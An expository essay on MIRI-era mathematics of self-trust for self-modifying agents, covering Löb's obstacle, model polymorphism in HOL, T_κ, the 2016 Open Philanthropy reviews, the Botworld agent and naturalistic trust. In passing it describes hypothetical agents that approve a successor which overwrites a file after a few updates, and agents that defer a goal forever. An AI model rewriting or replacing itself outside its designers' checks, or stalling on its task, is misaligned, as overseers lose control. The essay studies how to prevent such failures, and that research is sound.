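The proof of the reflection theorem builds a model of inner HOL for t = 0, another for t = 1, and so on, and these models may differ slightly. Fallenstein and Kumar explain in a footnote that this is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from. One proof covers all the models, just as one definition of the identity function covers all types.

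HOL also has ordinary polymorphism, since its definitions may contain type variables. According to MIRI, this caused the most important of the difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious. For example, the basic reflection principle fails for sentences that mention the type µ because µ is a type variable. Functions that work on many types, such as the identity function, cause another difficulty. The model must give each use of such a function the right meaning, but it can distinguish the uses only by the sets that represent their types. If one set represented two types, the model could give the function's use at one type the meaning it has at the other. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore label every set with the type it represents. They also build the model only for the finitely many uses that occur in the sentence being interpreted.

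The main drawback is how much the designers have to assume. They can't use "LCA t implies Safe t v0" to conclude anything about 50 updates unless they accept LCA 50. To conclude that v0 is safe for any number of updates, they have to accept LCA t for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain this from a Mahlo cardinal, a strongly inaccessible cardinal that has, among other properties, as many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it as it has elements. In standard set theory with a Mahlo cardinal added, one can easily construct a model of HOL in which µ satisfies LCA t for every t.

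They point out that this assumption is much stronger than the theorem requires, since a strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would be enough. They also note that the assumption is not uncommon in set theory and that researchers have used it to justify certain definitions in type theory, which shows that it is respectable but not that it is true.

It could be dangerous if three nested inaccessible cardinals turned out to be impossible and HOL could prove it. "LCA t implies Safe t v" would then be true for every t from 3 upwards, whatever v does, so v0 could accept a version that is safe for two updates and overwrites the file after the third. The designers' conclusion about v0 would still be correct, but it would cover only two updates.

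T_κ does not need large cardinals. It takes trust as an axiom, and people check from outside the theory that the axiom is harmless, so it needs only a true base theory. Fallenstein and Kumar leave the axioms of HOL unchanged, and their software does not support user-added axioms because these may be false. They have to prove within HOL4 that inner HOL is trustworthy. This proof needs a model, which the large cardinals supply.

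Model polymorphism is structurally closer to the older theory PAK than to T_κ because it keeps a tower, whose levels are HOL with t inaccessible cardinals. Each proof has to work for every t. T_κ is therefore the better choice for designers who want the fewest assumptions. The advantage of model polymorphism is that HOL4 has checked its reflection theorem, whereas people have checked the short soundness proof for T_κ by hand.

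### The reviews of 2016

To decide on a grant, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews in 2016 of five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. Two of its technical advisers and one external reviewer assessed the HOL paper. The other papers with outside reviews had two external reviewers each, but people with the right background for this one were hard to find. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the exception of the HOL paper. Its external reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Soares had put the probability that an external reviewer would rate it "good" at only 10 per cent, and had predicted that a few would dismiss it as an attempt to do something Gödel had proved impossible.

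The external reviewer nevertheless found two gaps. First, the paper uses self-replacing programs as its motivation but contains no case study of one, and the reviewer warned that the approach might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. Second, Fallenstein and Kumar define what it means for inner HOL to prove a sentence, but they don't provide an executable checker inside HOL that accepts or rejects a purported proof. The operating system in their example would need such a checker before it could install anything. Soares agreed with this review and said that Kumar was leading a follow-on project.

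One of Open Philanthropy's advisers questioned whether anyone needs unlimited trust. The adviser wrote that repeatedly adding reflection axioms should let agents build agents "up to any finite depth". This objection has some force against model polymorphism. Suppose that an operating system will never need more than 10,000 updates. Its designers could start with 10,000 nested cardinals and let each version assume one fewer than the last. Model polymorphism doesn't reduce the assumptions, since it needs the same LCA 10,000 to guarantee the same number of updates. But it removes the countdown, so all the versions can use the same replacement rule, and the last can approve a new version as easily as the first.

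Soares replied that finite approaches help in a sense but miss the underlying problem. MIRI was studying the failure of self-trust because it hoped to find the gap in the theory of reasoning behind it, not because it had arithmetical agents that it wanted to run and was "unwilling to pick a big number". This is a reason to study self-reference, but Soares thereby concedes the adviser's practical point. The adviser had also suggested that an agent might improve its parts separately, as long as each part keeps certain weak properties. Soares answered, without giving details, that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help.

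Both internal advisers doubted that the problem would arise in practical AI systems. One expected such systems to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it is useful. Soares agreed that advanced AI will almost certainly not run on logic, but argued that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method will probably not work well either. He said the HOL work aimed to encourage developers of verification tools to support programs that modify themselves.

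Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. Its advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research programme was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They were judging the whole programme, which included much work on other topics, not the quality of the HOL paper.

### The Botworld agent

The follow-on project was meant to supply the missing case study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $36,750 for a toy model of agents that reason about their own modifications. Kumar's proposal noted that the existing solutions to the problem of self-reference were pen-and-paper proofs that were hard to implement in current software. By September 2016, Soares described the work as "slow going" because HOL itself needed further development.

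*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) is a progress report presented at a conference in Asilomar, California. It uses a simulated world called Botworld, a grid in which robots can build, inspect, program and destroy other robots. The task was to construct a robot that could change itself into a provably safe robot with the same general design, the suggester and checker of the Fallenstein–Soares model. "Safe" might mean that a certain other robot survives.

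By then they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. They could also build on CakeML, a programming language with a formally verified implementation. Two important pieces were unfinished: the software library for model polymorphism, and Candle, a verified proof checker for HOL that would have filled the second gap the external reviewer had found.

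They described two difficulties in detail. The first was how the agent should run its suggester. The natural solution is a command that runs any code it receives as data, but giving such a command a precise meaning and a verified implementation was still a research problem, so for the time being they pasted the suggester's code into the agent's own program.

The second difficulty was the size of the proofs. Any proof the suggester writes about an action has to include, in inner HOL, a copy of Botworld, a definition of the agent's utility and the machinery of model polymorphism. Doubling the number of definitions more than doubled the time the 2015 software needed. Kumar and Fallenstein had started on a different library that treated as many definitions as possible as axioms instead of reconstructing them.

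They concluded that building a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more work than they had expected. They estimated four person-years, in addition to the more than 25 already put into the tools it would use. The reflection theorem fits on two lines, and almost all of this work would go into describing an agent and its world precisely enough to apply the theorem.

Kumar's team does not seem to have finished the agent. Creighton (2019) interviewed Kumar for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* after he moved to DeepMind. He said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in a HOL prover was a massive undertaking. His team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had "got a better sense" of what a prototype would require. He also mentioned logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical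 statements, as another possible solution.

No one appears to have published a working agent based on model polymorphism since then, but researchers have used parts of the infrastructure for work unrelated to agents. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach started from the description of HOL inside HOL4 to prove the consistency of a different version of the logic.

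Some programs that replace parts of themselves avoid the problem by limiting which replacements they accept. Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, lets a user replace its proof checker after proving that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. This condition only compares what the two checkers can prove. It does not require the step from "provable" to "true", so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. However, no replacement can prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested an extensible version of HOL that would accept any new checker whose theorems are all true. This version would need reflection.

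Amin's self-modifying interpreter is in some ways closer to the operating system. It accepts a change to its rules only with a proof that existing programs will behave as before. It has several levels, and the conditions for accepting a change at one level can be changed through the level above. But a fixed Lean proof checker decides every case, so the interpreter never has to establish that a new checker can be trusted. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

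In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace formal proof with statistical tests. Their system accepts a change when the tests show that it improves a chosen measure of performance. Yudkowsky objected to testing because small risks add up over many rewrites. Wu and colleagues address this by fixing a total risk in advance and dividing it among all future changes. If the total is 5 per cent, the first change might get 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5 per cent. Later tests must therefore be much stricter, and the system will reject more changes that would have been improvements.

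## How much mathematics each handover costs

Model polymorphism needs one more inaccessible cardinal for every update it covers. A T_κ agent needs only a true base theory T, however many handovers follow. But its proofs must hold even when κ is 0, so the agent can use no more ordinary mathematics than T already contains.

### What the index adds to arithmetic

An extended theory is conservative over the original one if it proves no new theorems in the original language. To see that T_κ is conservative over T, take any T_κ proof of a sentence without κ and replace κ with 0 on every line:

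1. The last line stays the same, because it does not contain κ.
2. An axiom of T that mentions κ, such as an induction axiom, becomes the same axiom about 0.
3. Each reflection axiom now begins with "if 0 > 0". T can prove any such sentence, because the condition is false.

With short proofs of the sentences in step 3 filled in, the result is a proof in T.

Suppose T is Peano arithmetic (PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove that PA is consistent, so T_κ does not prove it either. T_κ proves only that if κ > 0, then PA is consistent.

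Assumptions about κ recover the levels of the tower one at a time, where each level has the uniform reflection schema for the level below. Assume κ > 0, and suppose that PA proves φ(x), where φ does not contain κ. Since T_κ contains PA, T_κ proves φ(x) too. Its axiom then gives φ(x) with κ lowered by one, which is still φ(x). So T_κ with the assumption κ > 0 proves the uniform reflection schema for PA, and is therefore at least as strong as PA(1).

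Now assume κ > 1, and suppose PA(1) proves φ(x). By the previous argument, T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then φ(x)". Replacing κ with κ−1 turns this into "if κ−1 > 0, then φ(x)", and the condition holds because κ > 1. So T_κ with κ > 1 is at least as strong as PA(2).

The assumptions give no more than this. If someone proves a sentence without κ from κ > 0, replacing κ with 1 turns the proof into one that PA(1) can reproduce. Replacing κ with 2 does the same for κ > 1 and PA(2). In general, the assumption κ > n is worth exactly n+1 layers of reflection:

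| Theory | Its theorems without κ are those of | A theorem it gains |
|---|---|---|
| T_κ | PA | none |
| T_κ with κ > 0 | PA(1) | PA is consistent |
| T_κ with κ > 1 | PA(2) | PA(1) is consistent |
| T_κ with κ > 7 | PA(8) | PA(7) is consistent |

PAK, the 2012 theory that trusts the unknown level PA(K), is conservative over PA(1), because replacing K with 0 turns a PAK proof into a proof in PA(1). Fallenstein noted this in a later addition to *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* and concluded that it makes PAK, in some sense, "rather weak". Fallenstein found it more natural to define the theory as trusting PA(K−1) when K is above 0. That version is conservative over plain PA, like T_κ.

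### What the agent has to turn down

A program in Quirrell's game illustrates what AIK loses by this. When Quirrell shows it another program with code number q, it searches the first q theorems of PA(2) for 0 = 1. If it finds this, it self-destructs, and otherwise it takes the winnings. The program is harmless as long as PA(2) is consistent, because then it never finds 0 = 1.

AI(3) accepts this program because PA(3) proves that PA(2) is consistent. AIK cannot accept it, because that would require a PAK proof that the program is safe for K steps. Replacing K with 1 would turn this into a PA(2) proof that the program never self-destructs. Since q can be as large as Quirrell likes, PA(2) would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. AIK can accept itself and an endless sequence of variants, but it rejects a harmless program that AI(3), a lower agent in the tower, accepts.

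An agent with T_κ has a similar difficulty with successors that use a stronger theory. Suppose again that T is PA, and that the successor will act on any valid PA(1) proof that an action is harmless at all later times. If the successor can act at time t+1, the agent cannot approve it. Replacing κ with 1 in the approval would give a PA(1) proof that the successor does no harm at t+1, even if someone offers it a PA(1) proof that a harmful action is harmless. PA(1) could then prove that no such proof exists, and so that PA(1) is consistent.

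The agent can approve the same successor if the successor waits until t+2 to act. When κ is 0 or 1, the deadline t+κ comes before the successor has done anything. When κ is 2 or more, the agent has the two layers it needs to trust PA(1). It can likewise approve a successor that uses PA(5) and first acts at t+6. This is a short wait for a machine with a tick of one millisecond. But a PA(5) successor is back in the finite tower with only five levels left below it, so it is of little use to designers who want the line of successors to continue.

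Losing some mathematics matters less when danger builds up slowly. Suppose a device checks one PA(2) proof per tick, starting at time t, and causes a disaster if it finds a contradiction. T_κ can prove that switching it on is safe up to t+κ. If κ is above 2, PA(2) is consistent, so the device will never find a contradiction. If κ is 0, 1 or 2, the device makes at most three checks by then, and T_κ can prove their results by direct computation. Quirrell's program is harder to approve because it can run a search of any length within a single move.

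### The same theory with fewer layers

The loss also affects the line of successors. Fallenstein wrote a short note, *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*, at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists it alongside the note on an endless sequence of theories that each prove the next consistent. Participants wrote up these results during the workshop and in the days after it, in a form Fallenstein describes as "quick and somewhat dirty" in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013). MIRI catalogues the note on strength as a brief technical note with no report number, though most of the others have one.

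Its title refers to a loss in one formalization of the method. For T_κ, such a loss seems to conflict with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's claim that an indefinite sequence of agents can use the same theory. If parent and successor prove exactly the same theorems, it is not obvious what could be lost.

The decrease appears once κ has a value. By the substitutions above, replacing κ with a numeral n throughout the axioms of T_κ gives a theory as strong as PA(n). In the earlier line of agents A, B, C and D, A's guarantee rests on reading κ as 3, 2, 1 and 0, so these numbers also count layers of reflection.

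The agents' theories stay the same, but a parent can rely only on a weaker version of what its successor proves. Suppose that B proves some fact φ about ordinary numbers on the assumption κ > 4, so its proof needs five layers of reflection. A can accept "if κ > 4, then φ" only with κ lowered by one, so A learns that φ holds if κ > 5. An agent that built A and relied on A's theorem would learn that φ holds if κ > 6. Each handover raises the condition by one, although φ has not changed and A could itself prove that φ holds if κ > 4 if it had B's proof.

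The rising condition does no harm in the T_κ agents' own test, because the deadline t+κ comes closer as κ falls, so the agents never need to know that κ exceeds a particular number. It does harm when they need a theorem that does not involve κ and that T cannot prove. For instance, an action might be safe only if some strong theory is consistent, and the danger could appear at the next tick.

### Adding K > 1, K > 2 and so on

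In the same addition to the 2012 post, Fallenstein proposed repairing PAK by adding infinitely many axioms: K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on. No ordinary number satisfies all of them, so the list looks contradictory.

It is still consistent, provided the tower's theories are sound. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the new axioms. If the strongest of these is K > 500, interpreting K as 501 makes every axiom in the proof true, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. Logicians call this the compactness argument and also use it to show that PA has models with numbers larger than every ordinary one.

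The extended theory recovers the lost mathematics. Suppose PA(7) proves a sentence C that does not contain K. The axiom K > 7 implies that PA(K) is at least as strong as PA(7), so PA(K) proves C, and PAK trusts PA(K). The extended theory therefore proves everything that any PA(n) proves. It does not prove the single statement that PA(n) is consistent for every n, because that statement would imply the consistency of the whole tower and hence of the extended theory itself.

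An agent that acts on proofs in the extended theory would be safe for the same reason as AIK. If a proof uses the axioms up to K > 500, one can still replace K with 501, 502 and every larger number, which is enough for the safety argument. This agent would accept a program that AIK had to reject, the one that searches PA(2) for a contradiction.

The repair fails when the agent examines a copy of itself. AIK's argument takes the successor's proof that p is safe for K steps and replaces K with K−1. If the proof uses the axiom K > m, this substitution is valid only if K−1 > m. The parent has axioms for K > 1, K > 2 and every other particular number, but m depends on a proof that the successor has not found yet. The parent would therefore need to know that K−1 is greater than whatever m turns out to be. It has no axiom for this, and the general claim that K exceeds every number is false because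 K does not exceed itself.

One can show that no cleverer argument would succeed, at least if the agent searches for proofs without a limit. Suppose that the extended theory did prove the agent safe for K steps:

1. The proof uses only the new axioms up to K > m, for some m that we may take to be at least 1. Replacing K with m+1 turns it into a PA(m+2) proof that the agent is safe for m+1 steps.
2. So PA(m+2) proves that the agent never accepts a program that self-destructs on its first move.
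3. Now show the agent a program that searches PA(m+2) for a contradiction, as Quirrell's program did with PA(2). The agent accepts it, because the extended theory proves that PA(m+2) is consistent. PA(m+2) can confirm this acceptance by following the agent's search.
4. PA(m+2) concludes that the program never self-destructs, and therefore that PA(m+2) is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, this is impossible for a consistent theory.

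Even with a limited search, the parent cannot use the argument above to approve an exact copy of itself. It would need an axiom with a larger number than any the copy's proofs could use, but both searches stop at the same limit.

The repair works only if the designers give each successor one fewer axiom, as in the button example. IAFF-User-169 compared a theory of this kind with PA plus layers of reflection. The comparison is apt because, for T_κ, the axiom κ > 7 supplies the same arithmetic as eight layers. Designers have to choose between giving agents extra mathematics that eventually runs out and building an endless line of agents that can rely only on T.

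### Asking an oracle about κ

Squark, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tried to avoid this choice. Squark originally wanted a formula for measuring a program's general intelligence. The formula counted proofs in a fixed formal system, and a program that acted on proofs in that system might score badly, because the system could not prove that its own theorems were reliable. Letting the program use a weaker system would only start the countdown of the finite tower, so Squark replaced the fixed system with T_κ.

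The original T_κ did not suit the formula because an agent that knows nothing about κ cannot prove any useful bound on its expected utility if its goals concern only the time up to κ. So Squark removed κ from the deadline and gave the agent an oracle that answers questions of the form "is κ greater than n?". The oracle always answers yes, but the agent believes that κ is an ordinary number, so it expects the answer to be no for a large enough n.

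An agent may take an action if the oracle has confirmed κ > n for some n and T_κ proves that, if κ > n, the action achieves the goal. The number n can vary from one action to the next. This is the situation that defeated the endless list of axioms, but the parent can now argue as follows:

1. The successor acts only if the oracle has confirmed κ > n for some n, and T_κ proves that the action achieves the goal if κ+1 > n. In this proof, κ+1 also replaces κ wherever else it occurs.
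2. The parent asks the oracle whether κ > 0, and the oracle confirms it. The axiom of T_κ then lets the parent lower κ by one in the successor's theorem, which turns κ+1 back into κ.
3. The action therefore achieves the goal if κ > n. Since the successor acted only after the oracle had confirmed this, the action achieves the goal.

The parent never has to know n, because it relies on the successor having asked about it. The successor can ask about any number that its parent could have asked about, so the range of numbers does not shrink with successive handovers.

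Changing κ to κ+1 cancels the loss of one in the axiom. The same change did not help in Quirrell's game, where the number of safe steps rises with K, but Squark's goals contain no such deadline. The symbol κ enters them only through the oracle, whose answers affect what the agents do, and the successor interprets the same answers as being about κ+1.

Soares at first thought the variant reduced to the original method. When Squark pointed out that the goal had no time limit, Soares asked whether the agent would then put off pressing a button forever, and Squark agreed that it would. A T_κ agent presses the button at once because its proof has to cover κ = 0, where it cannot rely on a successor. The oracle removes that case, so each agent leaves the button for its successor to press.

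Squark responded by restricting the goals to those where any failure becomes certain after finitely many steps. The agent is guaranteed to achieve such goals. In Squark's example, the agents choose numbers in turn. They have to choose 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, one more than each square, but the first agent to leave the pattern may choose 0, which is the default action. Once it does, as in 1, 2, 5, 0, the goal is achieved whatever comes next. Leaving the pattern with any other number, as in 1, 2, 7, fails permanently. An agent that chooses 1 can safely hand over, because a successor that finds no proof chooses 0 and the goal is met. The goal "someone presses the button eventually" does not qualify, since a press remains possible after any number of idle ticks.

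Squark acknowledged that this trade-off resembles the one in Marcello's waterfall, because the agents keep their mathematical strength but hold a false belief and can delay forever. Squark saw one advantage over the waterfall, which is that this approach doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of a statement that the agents' theories cannot prove. But an agent with an oracle has to be sure that its successor also has a working oracle. This is easy if the successor is new software on the same machine. If the agent builds a second machine with a new oracle, Squark thought the agent could check that oracle only to some finite level of confidence, and did not consider the problem solved.

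### Counting down from an infinite index

Agents with the oracle believe that their line will end, because they believe that κ is finite. Squark tried to correct this with the variant that uses infinite ordinals. If the oracle confirmed that κ stood for at least ω, the first infinite ordinal, the agent was supposed to know that its line would never end. The ordinal had to be at least ω+1 for the agent to know that its successor would know this too, and at least ω+ω for it to know that every later agent would.

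Under the changed axiom, if the new theory proves a sentence about κ, the agent may accept that sentence with any smaller ordinal in place of κ. The theory is sound by the same induction as for T_κ, extended to infinite ordinals. If its theorems are true at every ordinal below ω, then its axioms at ω are also true, because they refer only to those smaller ordinals.

The argument for approving a successor failed because no ordinal comes just before ω. The successor proves its theorem for the ordinal just after κ, and the parent has to bring this back to κ. At ω, the parent may lower κ to a finite number such as 7 or 7,000, but the next ordinal is then also finite, not ω. Squark withdrew the formalism but kept the post online for the discussion beneath it, and maintained that the version with finite κ was correct.

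Infinite ordinals can still help an agent delay choosing its deadline. According to Soares, Fallenstein's stronger version, which allows this delay, relies on them. *Fallenstein's Monster*, a report that Soares wrote at the December 2013 workshop, contains an unpolished form of the technique. For example, an agent that starts at ω+5 can count down through ω+4, ω+3 and so on to ω without committing itself to a date. The next step down from ω must be to a finite number, such as 60 or 6,000,000, which sets the deadline. Every such countdown ends, so the agent cannot delay forever, but nobody has to fix the length of the delay at the start.

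## A theorem on another prover's screen, and what believing in κ would mean

An agent may also want to rely on a machine it did not build. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this naturalistic trust and count it among the things a rational agent should be able to do. Fallenstein examined it in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013), posted on the first day of MIRI's December workshop.

The post describes an AI that reasons in PA and finds an automated theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a statement only after formally proving it. The prover then displays a lemma that the AI needs. The AI can prove that PA proves the lemma, but Löb's theorem keeps it from inferring the lemma from this. To use the lemma, the AI has to check a proof itself, even though it knows the prover has already done so.

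The AI could fetch the proof and check it line by line. The mathematician Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that it would have to do this work despite already knowing the outcome. In an interview for MIRI, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), he gives the example of someone who wants to build a spaceship and writes a program to work out a tedious proof that it won't blow up. When the program reports success, a builder who reasons in a fixed formal system knows that there is a proof that the ship won't blow up, but still doesn't know that it won't.

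### When "provable" is good enough

Weaver's simplest remedy changes the agent's rule for acting but not its mathematics. The agent may take an action if it has proved in PA that the action is safe, or proved that PA proves this, or proved that PA proves that PA proves it, and so on. Suppose the display shows a lemma A, and the agent can prove that A makes some action safe. Then PA proves both A and that A makes the action safe, so PA proves that the action is safe. The agent can establish all of this, so it may act, although it never concludes that A is true.

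Fallenstein and Yudkowsky were sceptical at first. An agent with this rule in effect trusts A if it has a proof of A preceded by any number of layers of "PA proves that". Suppose the prover across the room displays statements that meet the same standard. When A appears, the agent learns only that such a proof exists for some number of layers n. Its rule requires a proof with a specific number of layers, so it can't use A unless the prover also displays n. The agent therefore fails to trust a machine that reasons exactly as it does.

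Weaver found a further gap. Suppose the builder can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis (still open in 2014) is true, and that a proof of the ship's safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The ship is safe either way, but the builder can prove only that it is safe or provably safe, and can't prove either one on its own.

Weaver's full proposal closes this gap with a new predicate, "A is warranted", which means that A has a perfect rational justification. The extended system can prove that all its own theorems are warranted, and the agent may act on "it is warranted that the ship is safe" as it would on "the ship is safe". In the example, safety is warranted in both cases, so the builder can go ahead. The system still has no general rule for inferring that a warranted statement is true, because adding one would produce a contradiction.

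These remedies suit a machine that only reports theorems. A successor that acts is harder to handle, as Weaver acknowledges, because the parent has to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver first suggests letting the successor think but forbidding it to act.

### The endless line of thesis advisors

Fallenstein came to think that the agent may be right to insist on knowing n, and used a parable to explain why. A young mathematician tells you about a surprising theorem in an invented branch of mathematics. When you ask for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has verified that he uses the same system of reasoning as she does and states only theorems he has checked beyond doubt. But he heard it from his own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on without end, in a world with an infinite past. Each of them verified that the previous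 one reasons correctly. You object that nobody has ever proved the theorem, and the mathematician replies that infinitely many people have, each in a slightly different way.

These mathematicians leave the proof to an endless line of predecessors, much as the procrastinating agents of an earlier section leave the button to an endless line of successors. Fallenstein concluded that a good solution must contain something that decreases from each advisor to the one before, so that someone has actually proved the theorem by the time it reaches zero. The finite tower of theories has this property because each advisor would have to use a weaker theory than the student. Weaver's rule also has it, but doesn't require weaker theories. If a prover establishes A only by watching another prover display A with the number 1,584, it has to display A with at least 1,585. Anyone who follows the numbers back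 through 1,585 advisors finds the one who proved A.

Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to answer that such a line can form only in an infinite world, and that infinite worlds cause many other problems. Fallenstein agreed that we probably live in a finite world. But PA and ZFC can describe infinite worlds, so a method of trust that fails in them can produce a contradiction in ordinary mathematics. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives the example of PA with an unconditional reflection schema for itself. Someone who had never heard of Löb's theorem could discover that this theory is inconsistent by translating the story of the advisors into a formal proof.

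Several commenters thought that the puzzle asked for too much certainty. One noted that any real prover has some small chance of error, which would undermine both the obstacle and the solution. Another proposed that trust should weaken with each link, until someone needs the theorem badly enough to demand the proof. A third saw no reason to trust outside proofs as much as one's own, and added that a careful reasoner who wants to treat them alike should doubt its own conclusions more. The reply to the first commenter was that a real system would need probabilities, but that nobody yet understood how to assign them to logical statements, and that an AI would probably still use deduction to reason about another AI's source code. This reply is fair but limited. The third commenter's advice is sensible for people, but it gives up the guarantee that the agent's designers wanted when they insisted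 on proofs.

A further comment extends the problem to an AI and its own past self. An AI on a laptop finds a proof of X, saves only the note "a proof of X exists", shuts down, and finds the note after restarting. If it may not rely on other machines' proofs, it is unclear whether it may rely on this one. An AI that knows X on Friday only because it knew X on Thursday may be repeating the advisors' mistake with its past self.

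### What a T_κ agent learns from the display

T_κ allows an agent to approve successors that act, so one might expect it to easily handle a theorem that another prover merely displays. Suppose a T_κ agent at time t controls the valve on a pressurised tank. If an arithmetical claim A is false, the tank will burst the moment the valve opens. The agent can prove that opening the valve never does any harm if A is true, but it has no proof of A. Another prover that also uses T_κ displays A.

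By the reflection axiom of T_κ, if κ > 0, then A holds with κ lowered by one, which is still A. The agent has to show that opening the valve is safe up to time t+κ, and it considers two cases:

- If κ is above 0, then A is true and the valve is safe to open.
- If κ is 0, the axiom gives no information about A. The deadline is t, but the tank could burst at t.

In the second case, the agent cannot take the action based on the display alone, even though the prover has found a proof of A that the agent could read.

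A successor passes this test because it cannot act before t+1, whereas the valve can be opened immediately. Oddly, the agent could build a timer that opens the valve at t+1 and cannot be stopped. If κ is 0, the valve is still shut at the deadline, and if κ is above 0, A is true. So the agent will not open the valve now, but on the same evidence it will set the valve to open one tick later.

The display may instead show a safety theorem that contains κ. Let t be 10 and read κ as 4, so that the agent needs safety up to time 14. Suppose the prover displays "opening the valve at time 10 is safe up to time 10+κ". With κ lowered to 3, the agent learns only that opening the valve is safe up to time 13, one tick short. If the theorem instead says that opening the valve at time 11 is safe up to time 11+κ, lowering κ to 3 gives safety up to time 14, which is enough for the timer.

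Longer chains of provers add more ticks of delay. If the prover itself learned A from another display, it can show only "if κ > 0, then A", and the agent obtains "if κ > 1, then A". After 1,585 such links the condition is κ > 1,584, and the agent can use A only for actions whose effects begin at least 1,585 ticks later, or about 1.6 seconds if a tick is one millisecond. The condition on κ gets weaker with each step back along the chain until someone has proved A outright, so the chain cannot be endless, and T_κ therefore satisfies Fallenstein's requirement.

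The agent does better if the provers report layers of provability, as under Weaver's rule. Suppose it learns that T_κ proves that T_κ proves A. If κ > 0, the axiom removes the outer layer and leaves "T_κ proves A". Lowering κ does not change this sentence, so the agent can apply the axiom again under the same condition and obtain A with κ lowered by one. By induction, the same holds for any number of layers, even if the agent does not know the number. So a T_κ agent can handle the unknown n that worried Fallenstein and Yudkowsky by lowering κ only by one, though it still has to deal with κ = 0.

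For the valve, designers can also combine the two repairs and let a T_κ agent act on a proof that T_κ proves an action safe, with any definite number of such layers of provability. The agent may then open the valve at once, because it can show that T_κ proves A and hence that T_κ proves the valve safe to open. Handovers still work if κ is above 0, because the parent can then remove all the layers from the successor's proof. This uses one step, which the tick before the successor acts makes up for. The combined rule lets the agent act on what it sees on the display even if κ is 0, although in that case it still doesn't believe what it sees.

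### A number about which the agent knows nothing

This raises Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's doubt about belief. People who study T_κ from outside can read κ as any natural number, and all the theorems are true under each reading. The agent cannot read its own theory this way, since to the agent κ is one particular number whose value it knows nothing about.

Nothing in the agent's world or source code fixes κ. This differs from not knowing the number of fish in a lake, which people could discover by draining the lake. The agent also can't treat all values of κ as equally likely, because no ordinary probability distribution gives every natural number the same weight.

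T_κ does connect κ to the consistency of the theories in the tower. If the base theory is PA, T_κ proves that if PA is inconsistent then κ is 0, that if PA(1) is inconsistent then κ is at most 1, and so on up the tower. This suggests reading κ as the number of layers of its own reasoning that the agent can rely on. But on this reading, if the tower is sound, the agent can rely on every layer and would be wrong to treat κ as a natural number.

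The same connection explains why the agent cannot move from "safe for κ steps" to "safe for ever". Suppose the device from the previous section, which looks for a contradiction one proof per tick, checks proofs in PA starting at time t+1. T_κ proves that switching it on at time t is safe up to t+κ. But the device eventually checks every proof, so "safe for ever" means that PA is consistent, which T_κ cannot prove when its base theory is PA.

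An observer can read κ as 1 in the agent's theorem "if κ > 0, then PA is consistent". The agent cannot, because the theorem's proof uses a reflection axiom about κ, and the same axiom about 1 would require the agent to trust PA unconditionally.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes instead that the agent hold a "metalogical" belief, kept outside its theory, that the theory is sound. An agent that expects its own logic to give correct results would expect the same of a proof in that logic from any source, and could delegate proofs to subordinates with more computing power. A reply under the post objected that this just produces a new system, which includes a belief in the old system's soundness but not in its own. The agent could trust provers that use the old logic, like the one behind the display, but not another agent that has the same metalogical belief.

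Calling the attitude "belief" or "knowledge" instead of "proof" does not help by itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's theorem holds for any operator that meets certain conditions, including one for knowledge. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) argues that even someone with a non-mechanical mind cannot consistently believe that their beliefs are consistent if they are aware of what they believe. If Schwarz is right, the agent's odd attitude to κ is less of a defect than it looks, because no one who reasons about their own beliefs in this way can consistently have the plain self-confidence we would like the agent to have.

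Weaver's own method for successors also uses unknown numbers, and they are stranger than κ. It gives each agent in the line a number, κ_1, κ_2, κ_3 and so on, each one more than the next. The first agent needs a proof that κ_1 layers of "it is warranted that" hold for its goal, the second needs κ_2 layers, and so on. The second agent needs one layer fewer than the first, and its proof supplies the missing layer. An endless descending sequence can't start from an ordinary number, so κ_1 has to be larger than every ordinary number. Weaver suggests thinking of it as "some unspecified very large number" and calls this fairly reasonable for a system that is admittedly nonstandard.

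Weaver also sees a "nonstandard flavor" in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Weaver said that a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong makes precise the idea that only nonstandard solutions are possible. T_κ is nonstandard in a milder sense than Weaver's system, since κ can be any ordinary number. Weaver nevertheless told Muehlhauser that parametric polymorphism was the most promising available direction, and that something essential was missing from how researchers had stated the problem.

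### An agent that wants safety in every model

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggest another reading, in which the agent wants only actions that are safe in every model of T_κ and has no particular value of κ in mind. A model is any structure, including a value for κ, that satisfies all the axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of the theory, so under this reading the agent wants the same actions that T_κ can prove safe for κ steps.

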